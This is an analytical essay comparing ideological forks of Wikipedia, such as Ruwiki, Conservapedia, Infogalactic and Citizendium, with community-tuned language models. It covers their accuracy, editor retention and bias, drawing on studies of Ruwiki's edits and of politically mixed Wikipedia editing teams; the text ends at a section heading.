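# What ideological forks of encyclopedias predict about community-tuned language models

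## What it means to fork an encyclopedia or a language model

An ideological fork of an encyclopedia is a copy that a group rewrites to fit its own view of the world. The original is usually Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since January 2001, because anyone may legally copy all of it. American conservatives, former Wikipedia editors in Russia and China, and others have made such copies or built competing encyclopedias. More recently, groups with similar complaints about mainstream chatbots have begun to adapt language models in much the same way. The encyclopedias have a record of two decades and the models one of only a few years, so the history of the encyclopedias may help predict what will happen to the models. This prediction rests on an analogy, which holds only as far as a wiki and a model work alike.

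### How a wiki works and what neutrality means on Wikipedia

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Clicking "edit" on a Wikipedia article lets a reader change the text, either in the underlying markup or in an easier editor that looks like a word processor. The software keeps every earlier version in a public revision history, so anyone can see who changed what and restore the old text. Editors argue about changes on each article's talk page. Administrators, who are also volunteers, can block accounts and lock pages. On the English edition, an elected Arbitration Committee rules on editors' conduct, but not on what articles should say.

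Wikipedia's main rule on content is the neutral point of view. Editors must fairly represent all significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. The article on the Earth leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth for this reason. Editors must also describe disputes without taking sides, attributing opinions to the people who hold them and stating uncontested facts plainly.

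The rule used to be worded differently. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and left in 2002, quotes his own draft from January of that year, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". He uses neutrality in its ordinary sense, that a reader should be unable to tell where the authors stand. When the reliable sources lean heavily one way, editors should let the lean show under the present rule but hide it on Sanger's reading.

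An encyclopedia's content depends heavily on which sources its editors count as reliable. Quillette's *Introducing Justapedia*, a sympathetic article about a newer alternative to Wikipedia, counts around 85 published sources on intelligence research and related subjects that Wikipedia editors had rejected as fringe or unreliable by July 2022. The dispute started with the article on race and intelligence. The count illustrates how a decision about sources can determine what an article contains, but it doesn't show that the editors were wrong about the sources.

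According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Sanger thinks Wikipedia has a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" worldview. One of his remedies is to allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, such as a pro-life and a pro-choice entry on the same topic. Wikipedia's rules forbid editors from starting a second article on a subject to escape the neutrality of the first, so people who want a page written from their own side have to put it on another site.

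### Free licences and the right to fork

Wikipedia is easy to fork because its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, change and republish the text, even commercially, as long as they credit the authors and release their altered version on the same terms. The term "fork" comes from programming, where an operating system forks a process by making a working duplicate of it. Programmers later used the word for whole projects that split in two. According to MeatballWiki, a wiki about online communities, a fork builds on everything the project had produced up to the split. A fork of Wikipedia therefore starts with the articles, but the editors and readers stay with the original unless someone persuades them to move.

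The first large Wikipedia fork was about advertising and had little to do with left-right politics. In February 2002 Sanger mentioned that the company behind Wikipedia might start selling advertisements. Within two weeks, most of the Spanish-language editors left, took about a thousand articles with them and started the Enciclopedia Libre on another server. Sanger later started his own fork, Citizendium, which required real names and gave people with credentials special authority over articles in their field. It began as a copy of Wikipedia and "unforked" in 2007 by dropping the copied text.

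| Project | Launch | Starting text | Founders and outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enciclopedia Libre | February 2002 | Copy of the Spanish Wikipedia | Spanish-language editors opposed to advertising |
| Citizendium | 2006 | Copy of the English Wikipedia, dropped in 2007 | Larry Sanger; authority for experts |
| Conservapedia | 2006 | None | Andrew Schlafly, a lawyer and activist; American conservative |
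| Metapedia | 2006 | None | Swedish far-right activists; white nationalist |
| Infogalactic | October 2016 | Copy of the English Wikipedia | Vox Day, a far-right writer |
| Qiuwen Baike | Readable from April 2022, open to editors from June 2023 | Copy of much of the Chinese Wikipedia | Former Wikipedia editors in mainland China; in line with Beijing |
| Ruwiki | Trial version June 2023, full launch January 2024 | Copy of the Russian Wikipedia | Vladimir Medeyko, a former Wikimedia official; in line with the Kremlin |
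| Grokipedia | October 2025 | Text by the model Grok, much of it adapted from Wikipedia | Elon Musk's company xAI |

### Forks, rivals and captured projects

The projects in this table started from very different positions, though people often call them all forks. Infogalactic, Qiuwen Baike and Ruwiki are forks in the strict sense. Infogalactic opened as a full copy of Wikipedia for its volunteers to revise, according to *Vox Day Launches Infogalactic Rival to Wikipedia*, a report on the science-fiction news site File 770. (Quillette puts the launch in 2017, but the forum user davislane1 (2016) shared the press release on 10 October 2016 in *Introducing Wikipedia 2.0*.) Ruwiki began with more than 1.9 million copied articles. On its first day, a strict fork is as good as Wikipedia on nearly every subject, and its differences come from later edits.

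A fork is not always the work of a grassroots community. Medeyko presents Ruwiki as independent of the Russian state. Victoria's opinion piece in Wikipedia's newsletter, *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors*, cites Novaya Gazeta Europe reporting that links Ruwiki's funding, an estimated 2 billion rubles, to Yury Kovalchuk, a media magnate close to Vladimir Putin. Victoria is a partisan of Wikipedia, and Medeyko has not named his investors. Whoever funds it, Ruwiki has paid staff and billboards across Moscow, so it is a poor guide to what a few hundred angry volunteers can do.

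Conservapedia and Metapedia are rival encyclopedias. Their founders began with empty wikis and wrote against Wikipedia from the first page, so they have gaps where a fork would have inherited text. *Conservapedia*, a content analysis of that site's key documents, traces the founders' complaint to what they saw as intolerance and inconsistency on Wikipedia. They wanted both open-mindedness and fixed positions on certain subjects, and ended up with something closer to a database of doctrine controlled by a small core group. *On Altpedias* (2019) groups several such alternative encyclopedias together as places that create and maintain their own "alternative facts". That is a reasonable way to study what they publish, but the difference between a full copy and an empty wiki matters a good deal for studying what happens when a group starts from somebody else's work.

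A faction can also stay and take over the project, which is governance capture. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for most of the 2010s. A narrower case on the English edition involved influence over one subject rather than control of the encyclopedia. A paper in the Journal of Holocaust Research accused a group of editors of distorting the history of Poland in the Second World War. Four days later, the Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative. It found misconduct by several editors and restricted them, but it could not rule on the articles' content.

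A group that captures an encyclopedia keeps its name, readers and place in search results, all of which a forker gives up. Forkers also tend to allege that the original has been captured. According to DiResta, Musk's stated reason for Grokipedia was that "the wokes" had already captured Wikipedia.

### Three ways to change a model's outlook

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. It uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on an enormous body of text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so others can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it.

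Publishing a model's weights lets others fork it, much as a free licence does for an encyclopedia, although some developers attach restrictions and many don't publish the training data. The bigger difference is that nobody can read weights the way they read an article. An editor who dislikes a sentence in Wikipedia can find it and delete it, but a model contains no stored sentence about abortion, so people who want it to talk differently about abortion have to change it indirectly.

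Suppose a church wants a chatbot that agrees with its catechism. It could use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The church would write a few thousand questions with answers its clergy approve, and the training would adjust the model's parameters until its answers resembled them. Or the church could write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, asking it to answer as a believing member of the church. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the old outlook returns if somebody deletes the instructions. The last option is retrieval, in which software searches a library the church has chosen, perhaps its catechism and sermons, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input along with the question. The model then draws on the church's material, but its general habits stay the same.

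Builders can combine all of these. In October 2024, Ruwiki also connected its encyclopedia to a language model by adding a question-answering service that runs on YandexGPT, a Russian model, and refers users to Ruwiki's articles.

A partisan chatbot is any chatbot offered as having a political or religious outlook, however it was made. The closest match to an encyclopedia fork is the community-tuned model, which is a model that a group outside the original developer has fine-tuned to express the group's own worldview. The group has its own copy, which inherits most of the original's abilities, much as Infogalactic inherited articles on chemistry. A rival in the Conservapedia sense would be a model trained from scratch on approved texts. Training a capable one costs far more than fine-tuning, which leaves this route mostly to companies and states.

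Capture also works differently when a company controls the model. There are no volunteers for a faction to win over, but the company's owner can change the training or the system prompt for every user at once. A chatbot made by adding a partisan system prompt to a rented commercial model has no real counterpart among the encyclopedias. Its makers have their own instructions but no copy of the model, which its developer can change or withdraw.

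### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) introduced the standard terms for a dissatisfied member's choice. Exit means quitting the organization or switching to a competitor. Voice means staying and agitating for change. Loyalty is what keeps people arguing when they could leave. In Hirschman's best-known example, which Lowenstein (2025) retells, affluent families move their children to private schools when public schools get worse, and the parents who stay behind to complain lose some of their most influential allies.

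Betty Wills began editing Wikipedia in 2011 and spent several years pushing for reform through its internal channels. She published an editorial about reform in the site's newsletter in 2020, then launched her own encyclopedia, Justapedia, in August 2023. Some founders of Qiuwen Baike had less choice about leaving, because the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's parent organization, had banned them. Joining a fork need not mean leaving Wikipedia completely, since one Qiuwen Baike founder expected some editors to work on both sites.

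In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that revisits his book of the same name, Hirschman (1980) concedes that he had undervalued voice. He had assumed that voice takes time and effort, while exit usually takes neither. But people can find taking part rewarding in itself when they see a public interest at stake. Customers stop buying a food that starts to taste worse, but they protest if it endangers health. An organization also learns more from a complaint than from a silent departure, which gives it almost no detail. If customers circulate among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses and may not notice that anyone is unhappy.

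Forking doesn't quite fit this scheme. Hirschman's departing customer leaves with nothing, whereas a forker takes a copy of the entire product and usually publishes a list of grievances. That makes exit easy and fairly public. But a fork does nothing for the people who go on reading the original, so on Hirschman's reasoning, an editor who believes that Wikipedia misleads the public has a strong motive to stay.

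Voice starts out weaker with chatbots. Users can rate an answer, complain in public or lobby a legislature, but they cannot edit or vote, and exit takes a minute. If Hirschman is right about silent departures, a developer whose conservative or religious users move to another app will learn little about why they left. This is an inference from the theory, and developers have other ways of finding out, such as surveys and tests for political bias.

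### What the encyclopedias can and cannot predict

The encyclopedias' record bears on four questions about partisan chatbots. The first is accuracy, both of the breakaway project and of the original after its critics leave. The second is reach, which is direct when people visit a source themselves and indirect when they meet its content through a search engine, a chatbot or a model's training data. The third is audience sorting, or whether people choose sources that match what they already believe. The fourth is radicalization, a change in someone's views towards an extreme. An extreme readership doesn't prove that a site radicalized anyone, since a white nationalist who reads Metapedia may have been one before he found it.

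On all four, large differences between wiki pages and chatbots complicate the inference from one to the other. A wiki page is public and the same for every reader. File 770 could set Infogalactic's article on Gamergate, a 2014 controversy over harassment and journalism in video games, beside Wikipedia's to show readers what had changed. Some forks have become harder to inspect (Ruwiki at one point removed the tool for comparing any two versions of an article), but readers can still see the page itself. A chatbot's answer goes to one person in private. Researchers can put test questions to the model, but that is not the same as seeing what it tells its actual users.

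Language models also adapt to their users. Infogalactic's designers planned to give editors perspective ratings and show each reader the version last edited by someone of similar outlook, so that supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump would see different pages about Trump. At launch, they had only promised this feature for a later update. A chatbot does something similar without ratings, because its answer depends on how the user phrases the question and what the user has said before. Evidence about readers who all saw the same slanted page may therefore understate or miss the effects of a slant that adapts to each reader.

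Encyclopedia forks and tuned models also differ in coverage. Forkers revise one article at a time and leave the rest as they found it, which limits the damage but makes the work endless. Quillette noted in 2023 that Infogalactic's article on Trump had not been edited since February 2022 and so lacked his indictments. A tuned model answers questions on every subject from the day it is released. Fine-tuning aimed at politics can also shift its answers on other subjects, and there is no list of changed pages to check. Tuning a model takes far fewer people, so the shortage of volunteers that has held back several encyclopedias need not hold back a model.

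Grokipedia falls between the two. It has fixed, public pages, like a wiki, but a language model writes them. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) objects that Grokipedia blurs established knowledge into "one opaque voice".

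## How forks copy, rewrite and maintain an encyclopedia

The Spanish-language editors who left Wikipedia in February 2002 could take their articles with them under its free licence, but doing so was difficult. Their unofficial leader, Edgar Enyedy, described the move nine years later in an interview with a Wikipedia researcher, published as *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011). The downloadable database was out of date, and the instructions for installing the software read "like hieroglyphics". Enyedy spent a week turning a spare PC into a server. An editor who worked at the University of Seville arranged hosting there, and the group then copied its articles across one at a time.

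Copying Wikipedia is now easy compared with the work that follows once the copy is online. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes downloads of every edition, and MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, is free. Victoria notes that Ruwiki copied the Russian Wikipedia and editions in minority languages of Russia, including Bashkir and Tatar.

### What Ruwiki changed

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how a fork copies, rewrites and maintains an encyclopedia. It compares Ruwiki with the Russian Wikipedia page by page, using records from May to September 2023.

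The researchers identified Ruwiki's changes using the numbers that MediaWiki gives to every saved version of a page. Each version has its own number and the number of the version before it, and the pages that Ruwiki copied kept both. The researchers searched the Russian Wikipedia's revision history for the pair of numbers from the latest Ruwiki version of each page. If they found the pair, the page was an unaltered copy of a past Wikipedia version. If they didn't, somebody at Ruwiki had edited the page, so they went back through its history to the last version that did match. They counted the differences between that version and the latest Ruwiki version as Ruwiki's own work. This kept them from attributing Wikipedia's later edits to Ruwiki.

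Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 (1.75%) of the 1,925,452 pages in the study. Another 17,745 (0.92%) were missing or inaccessible, and the remaining 97.33% were exact copies. On nearly half of the changed pages, the editors had altered only things like formatting, tags, references or images, not the text.

The changed pages made up 1.75% of all pages but drew about 14.2% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views, about eight times their share. Pages whose text had changed made up 0.96% of pages and drew 9.6% of views, ten times their share. These figures count visits to the original Wikipedia pages, so they show how popular the subjects were but not how many people saw Ruwiki's versions.

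The changed pages were also more contentious. On Wikipedia, they attracted more edits than the untouched pages, and editors had reverted damaging edits to them at almost twice the rate. Pages about the war in Ukraine and well-known Russians would be popular and disputed anyway, so these patterns don't prove that Ruwiki's staff chose articles because they were popular or disputed. Still, a reader who picked a Ruwiki article at random would probably find no differences from Wikipedia, while one who followed the news would find some quite soon.

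Many of the edits were tiny. Ruwiki changed the location of Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta, from Wikipedia's "Kherson region, Ukraine" to Kherson region of Russia. Its article on Vladimir Samokish, a Russian under Western sanctions, still mentioned the sanctions but no longer gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the pages that the researchers linked to both Ukraine and Russia. They removed mentions of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, from 2,358 pages and added the "Donetsk People's Republic", Moscow's name for Ukraine's Donetsk region, to 1,598.

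They changed the sources in the same direction. They most often added websites belonging to the Russian government or the administrations of occupied territories, and most often removed Ukrainian government sites, including one with information about sanctions. So a reader who checked a footnote on one of these pages would be more likely to find an official Russian account.

To sort the changes by topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini summarize each one in at most 40 words. An algorithm then grouped similar summaries into eight classes, which GPT-4o-mini named and described.

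| Class of change | Share of classified changes | What Ruwiki's editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 24.19% | Moved occupied places from Ukraine to Russia |
| Metadata | 18.24% | Updated templates, references and geographical labels |
| Cultural metadata | 11.77% | Added labels for places, cultural topics and age limits, such as 18+ on pages about adult films |
| War terminology | 11.24% | Replaced words such as "invasion" and "war" |
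| Caution notices | 10.37% | Removed a category that warned editors to take care |
| Sanctions | 8.23% | Cut references to the war from descriptions of sanctions |
| Medicines | 5.32% | Added a tag about Russian drug legislation |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.48% | Edited pages on these subjects and on notable people |
| Other | 10.16% | Made changes that fit none of the classes |

Changes about territory, war terminology and sanctions account for 43.7% of the 30,599 pages classified. That is roughly 13,400 pages, or seven in every thousand on the site. Much of the rest was housekeeping, and some was ordinary updating, such as a correction to the broadcast days of a television quiz show.

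The percentages are less exact than they look. At first, only 78.1% of the summaries fitted the class the algorithm had put them in. The class about LGBT rights had the worst fit, at 1.6%, and GPT-4o-mini moved most of its misfits to "other" when it sorted them again. The overall fit then rose to 92%, but the same model had written the summaries, named the classes and assessed the fit. The large classes are probably broadly right, since the counts of names and categories, which did not depend on the model, show a similar pattern.

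Far from all of Ruwiki's articles were edited to remove anything that might trouble the authorities, at least in its first months. Novaya Gazeta Europe, which Victoria quotes, reported that "all articles were edited" in this way, which may be fair for politically sensitive subjects. The study left out articles that Ruwiki had written from scratch, and Ruwiki's editors have had three more years to work since. A Russian blogger who compared the two sites in April 2025 still found mostly copied text, with exceptions on politics and adult subjects.

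These figures are relevant to choosing test questions for community-tuned models. If a tuned model differs from its original mainly on a few contested subjects, a test on randomly chosen questions will find almost no difference, even if the two models differ greatly on the questions users ask most. But fine-tuning can also shift a model's answers on other subjects, so the differences may not be confined to the contested ones.

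### New rules and new editors

If a fork of Wikipedia kept the same rules and editors, its articles would soon return to what they were before the fork changed them. Ruwiki replaced both the rules and the editors. Medeyko said he aimed to comply with Russian law, and only a limited group of approved editors can change the pages.

Many of these editors seem to edit while at work. In August 2023, 53.24% of Ruwiki's edits were made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, a little over a quarter of the week, compared with 40.06% on the Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that paid workers may do much of the editing, but note that the Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may be spread over more time zones. The window also doesn't match typical Moscow office hours, since it runs from 11:00 to 20:00 there. The sharp drop in edits at weekends is better evidence of paid work, and Medeyko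 had said before the launch that editors would be paid.

Qiuwen Baike's editorial line also comes from the state. Its founders revised their copy of the Chinese Wikipedia to comply with Chinese law and policy. On both projects, the government can change what an article may contain even if the editors' views stay the same. A volunteer who disagrees can't settle the matter on a talk page, because the people there didn't make the rule.

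Conservapedia's founder, Schlafly, set its editorial line. He taught home-schooled students and started the site in November 2006 after a pupil handed in work that dated events with "CE" instead of "AD". The site's "commandments" insist on B.C. and A.D. and require family-friendly language. Another rule allows administrators to block people who spend nearly all of their time arguing on talk pages and hardly any improving articles. Wikipedia also sanctions disruptive editors, but Conservapedia's rule fits poorly with the founders' complaint that Wikipedia was intolerant of their views. The rule reflects that a project that treats certain positions as settled has less need for argument than one that expects its editors to negotiate every sentence.

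Infogalactic, by contrast, planned to show each reader a version of an article that suited them. This would have required more editors than Wikipedia needs, because each disputed article would have several versions to maintain instead of one.

Citizendium had no political line. Sanger hoped its rules on real names and credentials would fix two faults he saw in Wikipedia, anonymous editing and too little respect for expertise. He had already deleted most of the site's copy of Wikipedia by the time it formally opened on 25 March 2007. It then had just over 1,100 "live" articles, according to Poynter (2007), a journalism organization that recommended it to reporters uneasy about Wikipedia.

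### Why Citizendium abandoned its copy

The copy was supposed to give Citizendium a head start, but Sanger reported that the first contributors were "disheartened" to find that they were expected to start by improving other people's mediocre work. Rough Type's *Citizendium dumps Wikipedia*, a blog post from the time, describes how Sanger then erased every Wikipedia article that nobody had yet edited so that people could start from scratch. He thought contributors would take more pride in work they had started themselves. He also suspected that forking suits software better than prose, because a program either works or doesn't, while people writing an article may not want to begin by expressing someone else's ideas.

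A commenter named Phil explained under the same post that a bad Wikipedia article has two problems: the text is wrong, and other Wikipedians will fight anyone who tries to rewrite it. Citizendium had removed that opposition but kept the faulty text.

Starting afresh helped for about a year. In October 2007, Sanger expected the project to double or triple in size annually. Participation peaked in early 2008 and then declined for years. Contributors added about 17,100 words a day in the second quarter of 2008, but only about 600 a day by January 2014.

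*Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) offers an explanation for why projects like this struggle. Benjamin Mako Hill interviewed founders and read some 3,000 pages of archives to compare Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts at a collaborative English-language encyclopedia. These included Interpedia, which began in 1993, and Nupedia, the expert-written encyclopedia that Sanger had run for Wales. Several built lasting communities, but none came close to Wikipedia's size.

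Hill suggests that Wikipedia drew more volunteers because people already knew what an encyclopedia was, contributing took little effort, and nobody owned the articles. Some earlier founders wanted to invent a new kind of reference work, and potential contributors couldn't tell what to write. Others concentrated on software. In Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report on Hill's talk at Harvard, one founder recalls assuming that content was the community's job and adds, "But there was no community." Wikipedia used simple, existing wiki software, which left Wales and Sanger free to recruit writers.

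The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only one of the eight projects was a great success, so almost anything peculiar to Wikipedia can look like the cause, and the founders of the others may misremember why they failed. Still, Hill's account fits the forks fairly well. They inherit a familiar format and working software, so neither can explain their trouble finding editors. But several of them made joining take more effort, by asking for real names, as Citizendium did, or for approval, as Ruwiki does.

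Hill and Sanger disagree about ownership of articles. Sanger wanted people to put themselves into their articles because he thought this would make them passionate. Hill found that weak ownership attracted more collaborators, perhaps because nobody feels pressure to write something brilliant when they can add a sentence and leave. Citizendium's decline supports Hill's view, although the project had other disadvantages, above all that Wikipedia already existed.

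Hill (2013) observes that the vast majority of volunteer collaborative projects never attract a second contributor. Records from a population of wikis also show that even successful projects tend to come under the control of a small group. So the small core that runs Conservapedia isn't in itself a sign of ideology.

### How many editors stayed

Comparable counts of active editors are scarce, and the best record is for Enciclopedia Libre. Before the split, 20 to 25 people worked on the Spanish Wikipedia every day, and about 30 more did so once or twice a week. Most of them left together for Enciclopedia Libre, and the Spanish Wikipedia, with almost no editors remaining, stalled for at least a year.

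Within two years, however, the Spanish Wikipedia had overtaken the fork. By 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, while Enciclopedia Libre had levelled off at about 45,000. Enyedy attributes this to volunteer turnover, with newcomers reaching Wikipedia first. He says almost all of the fork's remaining members were also contributing to Wikipedia by then. The Wikipedia entry *Enciclopedia Libre Universal en Español* lists 3,921 registered users in September 2023, one of them active, and describes the project as inactive.

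This fork had about as favourable a start as a volunteer fork could have. Its founders took the community as well as the text, and had a free server and a clear grievance. They still lost, because every volunteer community needs to replace members who leave, and the better-known site had many more potential replacements.

Ruwiki avoids this problem by paying people, some of whom seem to have come from Wikipedia. Victoria reports that the Bashkir Wikipedia lost 29% of its active editors, and an anonymous source in Russia attributes the loss to several of the most prolific leaving for paid work at Ruwiki. This explanation rests on one source, but it is plausible because a small edition can depend on a handful of people. The Russian and Tatar editions declined only modestly, in line with other long-established Wikipedias. Ruwiki's salaries depend on continued funding, though. The Great Russian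 Encyclopedia, an earlier state-backed competitor to Wikipedia, went offline after it lost its state funding.

### Keeping up with the original

A copied article starts to fall behind as soon as somebody improves the original. It is hard to say how fast this happens across a whole fork. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that most of Ruwiki's pages matched some earlier version on Wikipedia, but did not report how old those versions were. Infogalactic's neglected article on Donald Trump suggests that a volunteer fork can fall behind even on a subject its readers care about a great deal. Some articles, such as one about a medieval bishop, may be no worse after ten years without updates.

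A fork can refresh its untouched pages automatically by importing Wikipedia's latest versions, which the licence permits. For pages the fork has rewritten, somebody has to combine the two versions by hand, because importing the new one would erase the fork's changes and ignoring it would lose everything Wikipedia's editors have added since. Each further rewrite adds to this work. Ruwiki had 33,664 changed pages after a few months, and they were among those that Wikipedia's editors revise most often. A fork that relies on imports also still depends on the editors it broke away from and doesn't trust.

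Ruwiki also has the money to produce new material. РИА Новости's *Названа самая популярная статья на Рувики в этом году* (2026), a state news agency's report on the site's most-read pages, lists articles on esports in 2026 and on the fourth season of a television contest. The esports article can't have been part of the 2023 copy, although it may have come from Wikipedia later. In October 2026 the site opened a section on the Nuremberg trials, according to CNews' *«Рувики» представила тематический раздел о Нюрнбергском процессе* (2026). РИА Новости describes Ruwiki's method as automation and AI combined with expert checks. The description is promotional, but if it is roughly accurate, a paid staff with language models could keep up far better than Infogalactic's volunteers did.

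Community-tuned models also become outdated, because the original model's developer will usually release a more capable one. Updating them should be easier than updating a forked encyclopedia, since a group that has kept its training examples can reuse them on the newer model instead of reconciling thousands of pages line by line. The group still has to test the result, because the same examples may affect the new model differently.

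### Whether Enciclopedia Libre changed Wikipedia

Enyedy says the fork "was not intended to last" and was only a form of pressure, so he doesn't regard it as a failure. Advertising was the last of several grievances. The Spanish editors also resented Sanger's authority, the untranslated software and working unpaid for a site with a .com address. After the fork, Wikipedia stayed free of advertising, moved to a .org address and came under a non-profit foundation. Enyedy credits much of this to the fork, because he thinks Wales feared that other language editions would follow.

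The plans for advertising were real. On 2 February 2002, Wales wrote to Wikipedia's mailing list that he knew advertisements would be controversial, and invited objectors to pay for the site themselves. The passage survives in a reply by Mikkelsen (2002), who asked what the expenses were. Sanger's remark about advertising followed later that month, and Enciclopedia Libre opened on 26 February.

Three days after that, on 1 March, Wales called off all plans for advertising "for now". *Jimmy Wales on advertisement* (Sanger, 2011) reproduces his message in full. The timing fits Enyedy's account, but the message doesn't mention the Spanish editors. Wales explained that Sanger had resigned, so there was "a much less pressing need for funds". This is plausible, because the advertisements had been meant to pay Sanger's salary. Wales added that advertising might become necessary in future, which falls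 short of the public commitment Enyedy had asked for. The message also shows that plans for a foundation were already under way.

The Signpost's *In the news* (2011) collected the three men's conflicting accounts from that year. Wales denied that the fork had provoked "any changes of any kind" and said that he had never wanted advertising. His own messages from 2002 contradict the second claim, so the first deserves some caution. Sanger agreed with Enyedy that the fork may have "tipped the scales" towards a Wikipedia without advertisements. Sanger had no wish to flatter Enyedy, who had just called him a Big Brother, but he was also in a bitter dispute with Wales about who had originally wanted the advertisements.

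The fork probably made advertising harder to introduce, but it isn't the documented reason that Wales dropped the idea. The case that it led to the foundation is even weaker. Whatever influence the editors had came from leaving almost all at once, when Wikipedia was small and couldn't easily replace them. A group that tunes its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't take any labour away from the developer, so it has much less leverage. In 2011, Enyedy said he would like the fork's remaining contributors to return to Wikipedia, since the fork had accomplished its mission.

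## What happens to accuracy when dissenting editors leave

The founders of Enciclopedia Libre disagreed with Wikipedia about advertising, so their departure probably had little effect on what either site's articles claimed. A split over politics or religion is more likely to affect accuracy, because people check a text more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. A supporter of gun control is less likely than an opponent to notice that an article omits a study that weakens the case for gun control. If the two camps move to separate encyclopedias, editors on each site have little reason to look for errors that support their own views.

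On this account, a project that selects its editors by outlook should lose accuracy mainly where its members agree. Conservapedia's editors may correct each other well on chess, for example. The fork should lose more accuracy than Wikipedia, which loses only a few of its many editors. Several studies are relevant to this mechanism, but they measured teams within Wikipedia, not forks.

### Politically mixed teams of editors

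The most direct test is *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether politically mixed groups of editors produce better articles. Their 2017 preprint explains the method in detail and covers about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science.

The researchers inferred each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. If an editor added K bytes to these articles, X of them to the ones about conservatism, they estimated the editor's conservative share as (X + a) / (K + a + b). The constants a and b keep editors who have written very little near the middle. They then rescaled the result to run from −1, the most liberal, to +1, the most conservative. They defined an article's polarization as the variance of its editors' scores, which is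 0 when all the editors have the same score and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are at each extreme.

The study measured quality with an algorithm that predicts where an article falls on Wikipedia's six-step scale, from "Stub" to "Featured Article". It picks the right step 62.9% of the time and is within one step 90.7% of the time. In Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Misha Teplitskiy says the scale rewards articles that are readable, comprehensive, well-sourced and pitched at the right level. None of these criteria checks facts, and a well-organized article with plenty of footnotes can still be wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about accuracy.

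More polarized teams wrote better articles on all three subjects, after adjustment for factors such as article length and the number of editors. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. One unit is the difference between a team in complete agreement and one split evenly between the two extremes, but the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect scales as the model assumes, an increase of 0.04 would give a useful but modest rise in the odds, about 12% for a political article and 3% for the others.

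Like-minded teams did worse whether they were conservative, liberal or independent, according to *Finding Wisdom in Politically Polarized Crowds*, a post by one of the researchers. So the study doesn't support the idea that one side's editors are worse.

Disagreement might help by improving discussion on the talk pages. The most polarized third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. Polarized teams also argued at greater length, with fewer toxic comments, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. One editor recalled an intense conflict on a page related to homosexuality, but conceded that "the article is in a better state" because of it. Lone editors who challenged a like-minded group fared worse, and those conflicts often ended in bans. A dissenter on a partisan fork would usually be a lone editor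 of this kind.

Shared rules seem to matter as well as mixed membership. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, co-author James Evans attributes Wikipedia's success to a culture in which people can appeal to the site's guidelines. Without such rules, he expects shorter conversations, less collaboration and lower quality. Inviting a few liberals to join Conservapedia might therefore achieve little by itself.

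The study has two main weaknesses. It is observational, so editors who choose to work with opponents may differ from those who avoid them. Its measure of politics is also rough, because someone who writes a lot about conservatism may be a critic of it. Of the 500 editors invited to take a survey, 118 replied, more than half of them from outside the United States. The correlation between the editors' scores and their stated party was only about 0.35, based on 28 people.

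By inference, a group that writes its own fine-tuning examples has a similar problem, since reviewers who share an outlook tend to miss the same mistakes.

### Revision and bias on Wikipedia and Britannica

In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) studied political bias instead of quality. They matched 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same subjects in Encyclopædia Britannica, which relies on experts. They counted phrases that one party uses more than the other, such as "death tax", the Republican term for what Democrats call the "estate tax". They scored an article's slant as negative if it leaned Democratic and positive if it leaned Republican, and measured its bias as the absolute value of its slant.

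Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia slightly more so. Wikipedia's articles were also more biased, but much of the difference came from their length. They averaged 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778, so they had more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral, though the difference was barely meaningful. Its articles on immigration had a more Republican slant than Britannica's.

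The gap in bias between the two encyclopedias shrank as Wikipedia's editors revised an article more, and it became negligible for heavily revised articles. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of only about 0.01, while doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of 0.02. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors, still too few to remove its bias. Greenstein and Zhu had found in 2012 that most articles receive little attention and change only mildly from their initial slant.

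A strict fork inherits the revisions made before the split, but new articles on a site with a few dozen active editors will probably never get this much attention. Even editors with mixed politics would struggle to match the effect in such small numbers. This is again an inference, and it concerns wording more than truth, since an article that says "estate tax" throughout can still give the wrong rate.

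### Whether partisan editors moderate or leave

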